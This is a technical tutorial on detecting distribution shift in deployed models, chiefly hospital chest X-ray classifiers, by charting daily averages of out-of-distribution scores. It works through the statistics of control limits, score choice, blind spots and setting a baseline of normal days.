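# Monitoring distribution shift with daily averages of out-of-distribution scores

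## Single-input scores, daily averages and distribution shift

A machine-learning model's answers may become less reliable if the inputs it receives in use stop resembling the examples it was trained on. One way to monitor this is to give each input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unlike the training data (or some other reference set) it looks, and plot the average score for each day. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers. Its main difficulty is that the daily average varies even when nothing has changed.

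Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 100 chest X-rays a day for signs of disease. Tracking the model's accuracy requires a label for each image, meaning the correct diagnosis from a source more trustworthy than the model, but the labels do not arrive in time. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that a diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after the image, and that paying people to label images continuously can cost too much. Software can instead extract labels from radiologists' written reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that does this with a language model, and cautions that such labels may be wrong. Kore and colleagues add that a change that harms the diagnostic model may also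 harm the labelling software, so that the measured accuracy still looks fine.

Sometimes a model's influence on treatment makes the label unreliable. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, discuss an early-warning system for dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond to an alert by giving fluids and the patient's pressure never drops, nobody can tell from the record whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. The better the system is at prompting useful treatment, the faster its accuracy will seem to decay.

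The inputs, by contrast, are available as soon as the model runs. Kore and colleagues tested input monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. When COVID-19 arrived, patients with an unfamiliar disease appeared and many of the usual patients stayed away. A statistical comparison of recent images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the change, after some delay. The model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one), averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. This is good evidence that input monitoring can detect a real change that an aggregate performance figure misses, but weaker evidence that the change mattered for that model.

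Monitoring of any kind is still uncommon in medicine. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA has since asked, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), for methods already working at scale in clinics, including ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs.

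### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change over time in the population from which a model's inputs come. Much of the literature stretches the term to cover any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and it helps to see what the wider usage includes. Write X for an input and Y for its correct label. Their joint distribution factors as

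P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X),

where P(X) describes which images arrive and P(Y | X) describes which diagnosis is right for a given image. Either factor can change without the other.

If the hospital starts to serve an older population, P(X) changes while the right diagnosis for any particular image stays the same. Dolin and colleagues, like most writers, call this covariate shift. If the hospital instead adopts a new guideline that counts a faint shadow as a finding rather than as normal, P(Y | X) changes even though the images are the same as before. This is usually called concept drift. The model is then wrong more often, but no OOD score changes. Refining the score won't help because, as Mougan Navarro (2025) writes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, identifying a concept shift inherently depends on having labelled data.

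Label shift is a change in how common each diagnosis is. In a flu season, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on X-rays as before. Since P(X) is the sum of P(X | Y) P(Y) over the possible diagnoses, a rise in pneumonia normally changes the mix of images too, so an input monitor may detect it. Real events often combine all of these kinds of shift. COVID-19 brought new kinds of images, changed how common diseases were, and probably changed the correct diagnosis for some images that looked like earlier ones.

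A model can therefore lose accuracy without triggering an input monitor, and the monitor can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second point in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers and altered the internal representation, the 1,024 numbers that each network computes just before its final outputs, only in directions that the final layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places. A monitor watching a compressed version of the representation still raised an alarm in all six trials, correctly, because the representation had changed. Real shifts are unlikely to be this harmless, but the sensible response to an input alarm is still to pay for labels at that point and measure performance again, as Kore and colleagues suggest.

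### From one score to a daily mean

An OOD score can be used to catch individual unusual inputs or to detect a shift in the inputs as a whole. If someone sends a knee X-ray to the chest model by mistake, that image's score should be high, and a threshold on single scores should catch it. If a new referral contract brings in patients who are on average a few years older, each image is still an ordinary chest X-ray of a kind the model saw many times in training. Only the mixture has changed, and a mixture is a property of many images. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish isolated errors, which affect a single observation, from sustained shifts, which one typically cannot detect without analysing a stream of observations.

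The arithmetic behind daily averaging is short. Let the day's n scores be x₁, …, xₙ. Their mean is the sum divided by n. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely single scores spread around their mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). If the scores are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the daily mean, known as its standard error, is therefore

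standard error = σ / √n.

Suppose we rescale the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary days, which is possible for any score. With 100 independent images a day, the standard error of the daily average is 1/√100 = 0.1. Now suppose the population changes so that the average score rises by 0.3.

This shift is nearly undetectable in a single image. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an image from after the change outscores one from before it about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold at two standard deviations would flag an average of 2.3 images a day before the change and 4.5 after it, but counts this small vary too much from day to day for the increase to stand out. Averaging a day's scores reduces the noise by a factor of ten without changing the size of the shift, so 0.3 standard deviations for a single image becomes three standard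 errors for the daily mean.

Averaging also hides individual outliers. One bizarre image with a score of 10 raises the mean of 100 scores by only 0.1, a single standard error, which is too little to notice. This is why DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a software library, presents detection on single inputs and detection on batches as separate tools and calls neither sufficient alone. Batches also delay detection. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), methods that examined a window of images worked well once enough had accumulated, while methods that judged images one at a time responded faster with a modest loss of accuracy. The delay might be unacceptable for a drone, but a hospital watching for a change in its patient population can usually wait a day.

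Prompt labels would not fully solve the problem, because daily accuracy is also noisy. By the same formula, if a model is right on 90% of images, its daily accuracy over 100 labelled images has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so a fall from 90% to 87% is one standard error. The standard error is much larger for a disease present in only five of the day's images. If the model normally finds 80% of cases, the standard error of that rate is about 18 percentage points.

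One of DataEval's drift detectors uses essentially this calculation. It divides the difference between the mean scores of the new data and the reference data by σ/√n, but caps n at 75. The cap keeps the standard error of a very large batch from becoming so small that differences of no practical importance count as significant. As a result, the mean has to move by roughly 0.2 standard deviations before the detector reports drift.

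The figure of 0.1 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 100 scores are independent, which fails if, say, several images come from the same patient. The second is that normal days differ only by chance in which patients come in. In practice, Mondays may differ from Sundays in real but harmless ways, and larger batches do not reduce that variation. If either assumption fails, the true spread of normal daily means is usually larger than 0.1, so 0.1 is best treated as a lower bound.

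### False alarms, missed shifts and control charts

Control limits set how far the daily mean may stray before anyone investigates. Widening them reduces false alarms from ordinary noise but lets more real shifts go undetected. The table shows this trade-off for the example, assuming the daily means are normally distributed with a standard error of exactly 0.1.

| Control limits | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm on a given day after a shift of 0.3 | Same, after a shift of 0.1 |
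|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 (two standard errors) | 22 days | 84% | 16% |
| ±0.3 (three standard errors) | 370 days | 50% | 2.3% |

The chance of an alarm on any given day is only 50% because a shift of three standard errors moves the centre of the daily means onto the limit, so the mean still falls below it on half of all days. The hospital would wait two days on average for the alarm, which is tolerable. For a shift of 0.1 it would wait about six weeks. A rule that accumulates small deviations over successive days, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, would detect a shift this small much sooner.

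Plots of this kind are a century old. By around 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, had found that adjusting a manufacturing process after every departure from the average could make the product more variable. According to the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*'s entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart to work out which departures deserved action. In 1924 Shewhart responded with the control chart, which plots measurements in order of time, with a centre line and a limit on either side. Keeping the time order was new, since statisticians normally pooled their measurements before summarising them.

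The chart is based on a distinction between two sources of variation. Chance causes are the many small influences built into a process, while assignable causes are particular disturbances that can be found and removed. In *Quality Control Charts* (1926), Shewhart described a controlled product as one that varies from one period to another by no more than chance causes can explain. He recommended limits at three standard deviations of the plotted value, mainly for practical reasons. Across many industrial processes, those limits had roughly balanced the cost of investigating false alarms against the cost of missing real problems. The same balance may not suit a hospital, where a missed shift may harm patients and a false alarm may take up an analyst's afternoon.

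Later writers renamed the two sources common-cause and special-cause variation, and Feng and colleagues applied them to clinical AI. They propose that hospitals set up "AI-QI" (quality improvement) units to maintain deployed models with the tools hospitals already use on other parts of care. They describe common-cause variation as predictable and unavoidable. A model that forecasts blood pressure will always make some errors, which are acceptable while they stay within the specification, for example within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system, such as a drop in performance after the hospital changes how it treats low blood pressure. For a chart of daily mean OOD scores, sampling noise and ordinary differences between normal days are common causes, and a lasting change in the patients or the scanners is a special cause.

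Feng and colleagues also recommend charting the inputs when outcomes are hard to measure or come late, as at the X-ray hospital. They warn that traditional charts work poorly on inputs with many dimensions, where they can raise too many false alarms or miss real changes, and they suggest condensing images into fewer numbers first. An OOD score is the extreme case, condensing each image into one number.

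Their own demonstration is a simulation with one new patient at each time point. At point 30, the average starting blood pressure shifts slightly, and the relation between the inputs and the outcome shifts more. The alarm comes five points later. The simulation illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a ward. The paper acknowledges that very few studies have evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data streams, and that most of those used simulated data or one private dataset. Factories also produce much more uniform data than hospitals do, so limits copied from industrial practice may well work poorly in hospitals.

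Anyone building such a monitor has to choose a score and a daily summary, measure how much that summary varies over a baseline period of normal days, and decide how many inputs to average into each point. They then set an alarm rule and test it on simulated shifts. Finally, and preferably before the first alarm, they decide who will investigate alarms and what those people will check.

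## Choosing the score and the daily summary

Two convenient inputs for an OOD score are a classifier's output probabilities and its feature vector, the list of numbers (512 in ResNet-18, a common image network) that it computes just before the output. An output score takes almost no extra computation and needs no reference data. A feature score usually retains more information about the image, but it requires an estimate of what normal features look like.

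### Three common scores

The maximum softmax probability comes from the output. For each of K possible classes, the last layer produces a number z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The score is the largest softmax probability, and a low value suggests an unusual input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Their confidence can still be high on unfamiliar inputs. The paper's digit classifier was on average 91% confident about pure random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits. The score therefore separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90 (here, the chance that a random noise image gets a lower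 score than a random digit image). A monitor should compare confidence with its usual level and not read it as the chance that a prediction is right. Many chest X-ray models give a separate yes-or-no probability for each finding, with no softmax across findings, so a feature score is simpler for them.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector x lies from the mean μ of the reference features, allowing for how much those features normally vary:

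distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where S is the covariance matrix of the reference features. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to counting standard deviations from the mean on each feature and combining the counts by Pythagoras's theorem. A high value is unusual. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a separate mean for each class, with one covariance matrix for all of them, and took the distance to the nearest class. Their score is the negative of the squared distance, so in their version a high value is normal. It is easy to trip over this when borrowing code.

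Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the feature vector and the reference mean:

similarity = (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so a low value indicates an unusual image. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tried both cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance in an FDA-led monitor for radiology images. They note that cosine similarity assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, whereas Mahalanobis distance suits features that are roughly Gaussian. Mahalanobis distance also needs an invertible covariance matrix, which for 512 features requires more than 512 reference images, and preferably many times that.

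The three scores can disagree badly, as in a toy classifier with two classes and two features. The features are uncorrelated, with a reference mean of (4, 3) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The last layer uses the first feature as z₁ and the second as z₂.

| Features of the image | Maximum softmax probability (low = unusual) | Mahalanobis distance (high = unusual) | Cosine similarity (low = unusual) |
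|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), the reference mean | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | 0.95 | 2 | 0.98 |
| (4, 5) | 0.73 | 4 | 0.97 |
| (8, 6) | 0.88 | 7.2 | 1 |

The images at (6, 3) and (4, 5) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the second has twice the Mahalanobis distance because the feature in which it differs from the mean normally varies half as much. The image at (8, 6) has by far the largest Mahalanobis distance of the three, but it is perfectly normal by cosine similarity because it is the mean doubled. The softmax score does not separate any of the three from normal images, since the classifier is at least as confident about each as about the mean. Lee and colleagues explain that softmax confidence can stay high for an abnormal input far from the boundary between classes.

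Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Adjusting each image slightly before scoring and taking a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%. Mahalanobis++, a more recent refinement that *MahaVar* (2026) credits to Müller and Hein, scales every feature vector to length one before measuring the distance. This improves benchmark results, but in the toy example it would put (8, 6) at the same point as the mean image.

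It is simplest to multiply the softmax and cosine scores by −1 before charting them, so that higher values always mean more unusual inputs. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) does this in its softmax rule, which flags an input when the negated maximum softmax probability exceeds a threshold. Flipping the sign does not change the AUROC. The chart still needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because some shifts lower the daily mean. For example, if a hospital starts sending its difficult cases elsewhere, the remaining images may be unusually easy.

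### Why a weak score can be good enough

Rescale the score as before, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary days. Suppose a fraction e of the day's inputs now comes from a new source, whose scores average D instead of 0. The expected daily mean is

(1 − e) × 0 + e × D = eD.

For a day of n independent inputs, the daily average moves by eD√n standard errors. A score with a small D is poor at picking out single images, but its daily average can still detect a shift if n is large and e is close to 1. If only a few inputs change, e is small too, and eD√n may be tiny.

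In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs, RESISC45, and tested them on photographs from two others, keeping only the types of scene that the collections share. Their ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on familiar images to 84.4% on UCMerced, one of the new collections. Yet none of the six OOD scores they tried was good at telling UCMerced images from familiar ones. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, with 0.724 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.773, the best, for the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, every score had a false-positive rate of at least 83%.

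Windows of 16, 32 or 64 images did better. Almansour and Tonguz ran eight statistical detectors that compared the features in each window with reference features, and the detectors generally caught a larger share of shifted windows as window size increased. The Cramér–von Mises test consistently detected a high share even with 16 images, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance needed far more images. These results give limited support for daily averages because the detectors compared whole distributions of features, not mean scores. Also, every window scored came entirely from the new collection, and Almansour and Tonguz report no alarm rate for windows of familiar images, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

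How well averaged scores would have done is a calculation, not a result of the study. Assume that familiar and shifted scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of A then corresponds to a displacement of

D = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For A = 0.724, D is about 0.84. If all 64 images in a window come from the new collection, the mean moves by 0.84 × √64 = 6.7 standard errors, which is unmistakable. About 26 images would give a 90% chance of crossing a limit set at three standard errors.

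Suppose that only 4% of the images come from the new collection. The mean then moves by 0.04 × 0.84 = 0.034, and the same 90% chance requires about 16,000 images, which is more than five months of images for a hospital with 100 X-rays a day. The required n is proportional to 1/(eD)², so reducing e from 1 to 0.04 multiplies it by 25², or 625. Switching to the Mahalanobis distance, with D of about 1.06, would reduce n to about 10,000. This is a worthwhile saving, but none of these six scores can make up for a small e.

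Even 16,000 images is an optimistic figure. The daily average of that many images has a standard error of 0.008, but harmless differences of about 0.03 between normal days would be enough to hide the shift completely.

### The mean and its alternatives

The expected daily mean rises by the same amount, eD = 0.3, when every score rises by 0.3 and when 3% of scores rise by 10, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Other summaries can, and the table shows how far five of them are expected to move for 100 independent, normally distributed scores, in units of each summary's standard error on ordinary days.

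| Daily summary | Every score rises by 0.3 | 3% of scores rise by 10 | Spread grows by half, mean unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Median | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Fraction of scores above 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 14 | 7.1 |

Of the five summaries, the mean is best at detecting a small shift in the whole population. The median is nearly as good and hardly responds to a few extreme scores. That helps if a handful of corrupted files turns up every week and nobody wants an alarm for them, but it makes the median a poor choice for detecting such files.

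For rare but gross errors, the best simple summary is a count of scores above a very high threshold. On ordinary days, a score above 4 would appear about once in 316 days, so an alarm at the first such score has roughly the false-alarm rate of a three-standard-error limit on the mean. This rule raises an alarm on 95% of days if the scores of 3% of images rise by 10, compared with about 48% for the mean, but on only 1% of days if every image's score rises by 0.3. Real scores often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so the threshold should come from baseline data rather than a normal table. The limit for the standard deviation should too, because the standard deviation performs very well in the table but is much noisier when ordinary days contain occasional extremes.

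Testing the whole distribution avoids having to guess which feature will change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the cumulative distribution of the day's scores (for each value s, the fraction of scores at or below s) with that of the reference scores. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions at any s. A change in the mean, spread or shape of the scores can increase this difference.

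This generality makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test somewhat less sensitive. With 100 scores and a large reference set, the threshold for the gap has to be about 0.18 to give the same false-alarm rate as three-standard-error limits. A rise of 0.3 in every score produces a true gap of only 0.12. The threshold falls to that level at about 230 images a day, whereas the mean reaches its limit at 100. The test is even worse at detecting a few extreme scores, because a change in 3% of inputs can't produce a true gap wider than 0.03.

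The maximum mean discrepancy does without the OOD score altogether and compares feature vectors. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when two inputs are similar. Then

MMD² = (average k within the day) + (average k within the reference set) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If both sets come from the same population, the three terms cancel except for sampling noise. If the day's images resemble one another more than they resemble the reference images, the result is positive. Zamzmi and colleagues note that Kore and colleagues used this measure on the Ontario X-rays. The measure is useful for detecting changes that move the features in a new direction without changing the OOD score. However, the monitor needs access to reference data, and an alarm gives less information about what changed.

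A monitor can use more than one summary. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, scores each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in a pool of reference inputs. It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a moving window of per-decision signals alongside a CUSUM chart, and sets every alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise a false alarm. For a hospital, a chart of the daily mean and a second chart of either the standard deviation or the count of extreme scores would detect most of the same shifts and be easier to explain to the people who have to respond.

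### The typicality test

Work on generative models provides a well-documented precedent for averaging a score over a batch because single scores mislead. A generative model of images learns the distribution of its training images and can compute a likelihood, p(x), for any new image. However, a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an unusual image. Glow, a generative model, was trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and gives the house numbers of SVHN higher likelihoods than its own training data.

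*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason why an image with an unusually high likelihood may be as abnormal as one with an unusually low likelihood. In a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with unit variance, the density is highest at the centre, but when d is large there is so little volume near the centre that almost every sample lies at a distance of about √d from it. The region where samples fall is called the typical set.

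Their test takes a batch of M images, averages −log p(x) over it, and raises an alarm if the result is too far from the average on the training data in either direction:

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − (training average) | > ε.

To set ε, they drew 50 random batches of size M from held-out normal images and took the 99th percentile of the deviations. With 50 batches, that percentile is practically the largest deviation, though they found drawing more batches made little difference. Apart from the choice of score, the method is a daily mean with a two-sided control limit. The limit accounts only for sampling noise, because all the random batches come from one pool of images and none represents a different day.

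For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. Nalisnick and colleagues also compared it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same likelihoods. With two images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected nothing, because two scores can't produce a significant gap. With 25 images, it sometimes did better than the mean. For example, with Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, it flagged 89% of CIFAR-10 batches, compared with 74% for the mean. As in the calculations above, the mean works with smaller batches when it moves a lot, while the full distribution helps when the batch is larger and the shape changes too.

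Larger batches did not always make the typicality test reliable. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150.

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, used batches differently. They studied models with batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. After training, the mean and variance normally come from the whole training set, but Song and colleagues computed them from the current batch. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, this barely changed the likelihood of normal batches. The likelihood of handwritten digits fell sharply, with bits per pixel value rising from 1.74 to 9.47 (more bits mean a lower likelihood).

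Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, objected that methods of this kind assume a batch is either all normal or all unusual, which is unrealistic in most applications. This is a fair criticism of the evidence. Every case in the unfamiliar batches of the typicality experiments was unfamiliar (e = 1), so a detection rate of 100% is little evidence of how the method would perform on a day when 4% of patients are new. The objection matters less for the method itself, because the daily mean still moves by eD when the batch is mixed. A hospital wants to know whether its patient population has changed, which doesn't require a batch to be all normal or all unusual.

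*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tested typicality on one image at a time by comparing an ordinary likelihood threshold with a two-sided one. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, the two-sided rule raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 against CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Checking both directions can therefore weaken detection when the likelihood falls, as expected. Wang and colleagues also found that simple correlations between pixels are often enough to tell these benchmark collections apart, which is a reason to expect less from any of the methods when the new X-rays come from a slightly different group of patients.

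Typicality also performed poorly as a test for single images in the most recent results. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured AUROCs of 0.79 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.42, which is worse than chance, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Their own method converts an image back into the random noise from which a generative model would have produced it, then checks whether the result looks like independent Gaussian noise. It reached 0.95 and 0.67 on the same comparisons. Large patches of constant background looked abnormal to this method even in normal images, which could matter for radiology because X-rays often have plain black borders.

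A score with an AUROC of 0.42 is useless for flagging single images, but its daily mean may still reveal a shift. Under the same equal-spread assumption as before, this AUROC corresponds to a displacement of −0.28 standard deviations, so 100 fully shifted images would lower the mean by 2.8 standard errors. The lower control limit would then have a fair chance of detecting the shift. These figures are only a rough guide because the equal-spread assumption is doubtful here. Bomatter and colleagues attribute such failures to overlapping likelihood distributions with different widths.

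### Two blind spots

The best reason to chart the spread of the scores as well as their mean is that opposite shifts can cancel out in the mean. Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and the cleaner images score 1 lower than before, while a new clinic sends older patients whose images score 1 higher. If each group makes up half of the day's images, the mean and median both stay at 0, however many images there are. But the standard deviation of the day's scores rises from 1 to 1.41, an increase of about six standard errors for 100 images.

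Wang and colleagues constructed a similar failure inside a single input. They imagined a transformation that turns normal images into independent numbers whose squares average 1, and an abnormal image that becomes two alternating numbers whose squares also average 1. A test of the average square misses the abnormal image, but a test for correlation between each number and the one two places later detects the repetition. The order of inputs within a day can also carry information, for instance when a fault affects only the night shift, and every summary in the table above discards that order.

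Monitoring the scores also misses any change that leaves their distribution as it was. D and eD are then both zero, and neither a larger batch nor a better summary of the scores will help. Nalisnick and colleagues found this problem with PixelCNN, another generative model. After training on Fashion-MNIST, it gave almost the same distribution of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a collection of printed letters, as to Fashion-MNIST. The mean and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test each flagged about 1% of letter batches at M = 25, no more than expected by chance. The maximum mean discrepancy, which used the images themselves and the model's gradients, flagged all letter batches at M = 10. On handwritten digits, however, it flagged only 27% of batches of that size, while the mean flagged all of them.

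Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to what Glow-type generative models learn. These models predict each pixel largely from its neighbours, which works on almost any structured picture, so their likelihoods reflect local texture more than what the picture shows. Classifier scores can also miss changes. Badea and colleagues altered an X-ray classifier's internal representations without changing any of its outputs, so no softmax score could have detected the alterations. Zamzmi and colleagues found that basic image statistics and texture measures could not even distinguish chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image on a control chart, so they used features from trained networks instead.

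A hospital can check for this second blind spot in advance. If it is worried about children's X-rays, or about images from a particular scanner, it can collect a few hundred of them, score them, and see how far their mean lies from the reference mean. If D is close to zero, the hospital needs another score. Charting one score from the output and one from the features is a reasonable hedge against changes nobody thought to collect examples of, although each chart adds false alarms. Two independent charts that each give a false alarm every 370 days will together give one about every 185 days.

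## Measuring how much normal days vary

Setting control limits requires the expected daily mean and how much it normally varies. Both come from a baseline period of days that the hospital accepts as normal. The standard error of 0.1 used so far in the X-ray example covers only sampling noise.

### Building the baseline period

Training data is the most convenient source for a baseline, but a poor one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the FDA-led radiology project, takes its centre line and limits from the scores of the training images. It describes the limits as three standard deviations of single-image scores, for both single images and daily averages. The average of 100 independent images would have to move 30 standard errors from the centre line to cross such a limit, so only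 a very large shift would be detected.

New images also tend to score higher than the images used to set up the score, even when both come from the same population. Suppose software estimates the mean and covariance of 512 Gaussian features from 2,000 reference images. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages 512 over those images but about 689 over new images from the same population, because the estimated covariance matrix partly fits random variation specific to the reference images. A chart centred on the reference images' average score would therefore raise an alarm every day.

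The baseline should therefore consist of dated images from the deployed system that were not used to train the model or set up the score. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) trained a chest X-ray classifier at Massachusetts General Hospital on images from July to September 2019, used October to December as the reference period and monitored the next 18 months. To measure normal variation, they compared each 30-day window in the reference period with the rest of that period. Three months contain only three non-overlapping 30-day windows, so this estimate is rougher than the number of windows suggests. The reference period also includes no spring or summer.

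Days with known incidents, such as a scanner fault or a failed data transfer, should be left out of the baseline. A day should be removed only for a documented cause, not merely because its mean is high or low. Deleting the highest 5% and lowest 5% of normal days makes the standard deviation of the remaining days 21% too small. Limits meant to give a false alarm every 370 days then give one about every 56 days.

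A preliminary chart of the baseline can show which days to examine more closely. Its limits need to be slightly wider than usual because it tests many days at once. In *Shewhart-type Charts in Some Nonstandard Situations*, Yao and Chakraborti calculate that with 50 normal baseline batches, limits at 3.42 standard deviations leave a 5% chance that at least one batch falls outside.

### Sampling noise plus day-to-day variation

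Let σ be the standard deviation of single scores within a day, and let t be the standard deviation of the real day-to-day variation. In other words, t is the spread that the daily means would still have if every day brought an unlimited number of images. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

variance of the daily mean = t² + σ²/n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The table assumes that σ = 1 and t = 0.1, and that the hospital ignores t and sets its limits at three standard errors.

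| Images a day | Standard error | True standard deviation of the daily mean | Normal days outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1005 | 76.5% |

At 100 images a day, the hospital gets a false alarm about once a month instead of once a year. At 10,000 images a day, the chart is useless because it flags about three in four normal days. The limits are closer to the centre line, but the daily means vary almost as much as they did with fewer images.

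Merkow and colleagues found something similar in real data when they analyzed their own X-rays with the kind of test that Kore and colleagues had used in Ontario. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if only sampling noise were present. The p-value regularly crossed the alarm threshold when no substantial shift had occurred.

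Simulations often leave out real day-to-day variation. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days, drawing each day's batch at random from a single dataset of about 30,000 people. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.4 false alarms or fewer per 30 days at every batch size from 50 to 500. The population stability index, which compares the proportions of values in ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on almost none with batches of 250 or more. These results are useful evidence about sampling noise, but the simulated days had no other variation (t = 0) because every batch came from the same pool. In a hospital where days really do vary, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would raise more false alarms as the batches grew.

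Both parts of the variance can come from the same baseline days. For each day, calculate the mean and the variance of its scores. The average of the daily variances estimates σ². The variance of the daily means, V, estimates the whole sum, so

t² = V − σ²/n.

If 60 days with 100 images each have an average within-day variance of 1 and daily means with a variance of 0.02, then t² = 0.02 − 1/100 = 0.01 and t = 0.1. A negative value for t² means t is too small to distinguish from zero. If the number of images, n, varies from day to day, the average of 1/n over the baseline days replaces 1/n.

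SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, a software manual, applies the same formula to film manufacturing, with four measurements in each sample. The estimated variance is 19.25 between samples and 39.68 within them. The standard deviation of a sample mean is therefore √(19.25 + 39.68/4) = 5.4, compared with 3.15 from sampling noise alone. Limits based only on sampling noise would flag about 8% of ordinary samples.

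### Limits from the observed spread

The simplest remedy is to set the limits at three standard deviations of the observed daily means, without separating the two parts of their variation. SAS describes this as an individuals chart, because it treats each mean as a single measurement. In the example, the limits move from ±0.3 to ±0.42, and the average time between false alarms returns to 370 days. After a shift of 0.3, the wider limits also reduce the chance of an alarm on a given day from 50% to 19%.

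An individuals chart usually estimates the standard deviation by dividing the average absolute difference between successive days by 1.128, the average distance between two independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1. A slow drift during the baseline inflates the ordinary standard deviation but hardly affects this estimate. However, the estimate is too low if neighbouring days resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next, it is 29% too low, and the chart flags 3.4% of normal days. Calculating the standard deviation both ways is useful because a large disagreement suggests a trend, a season or some other pattern that the baseline should account for.

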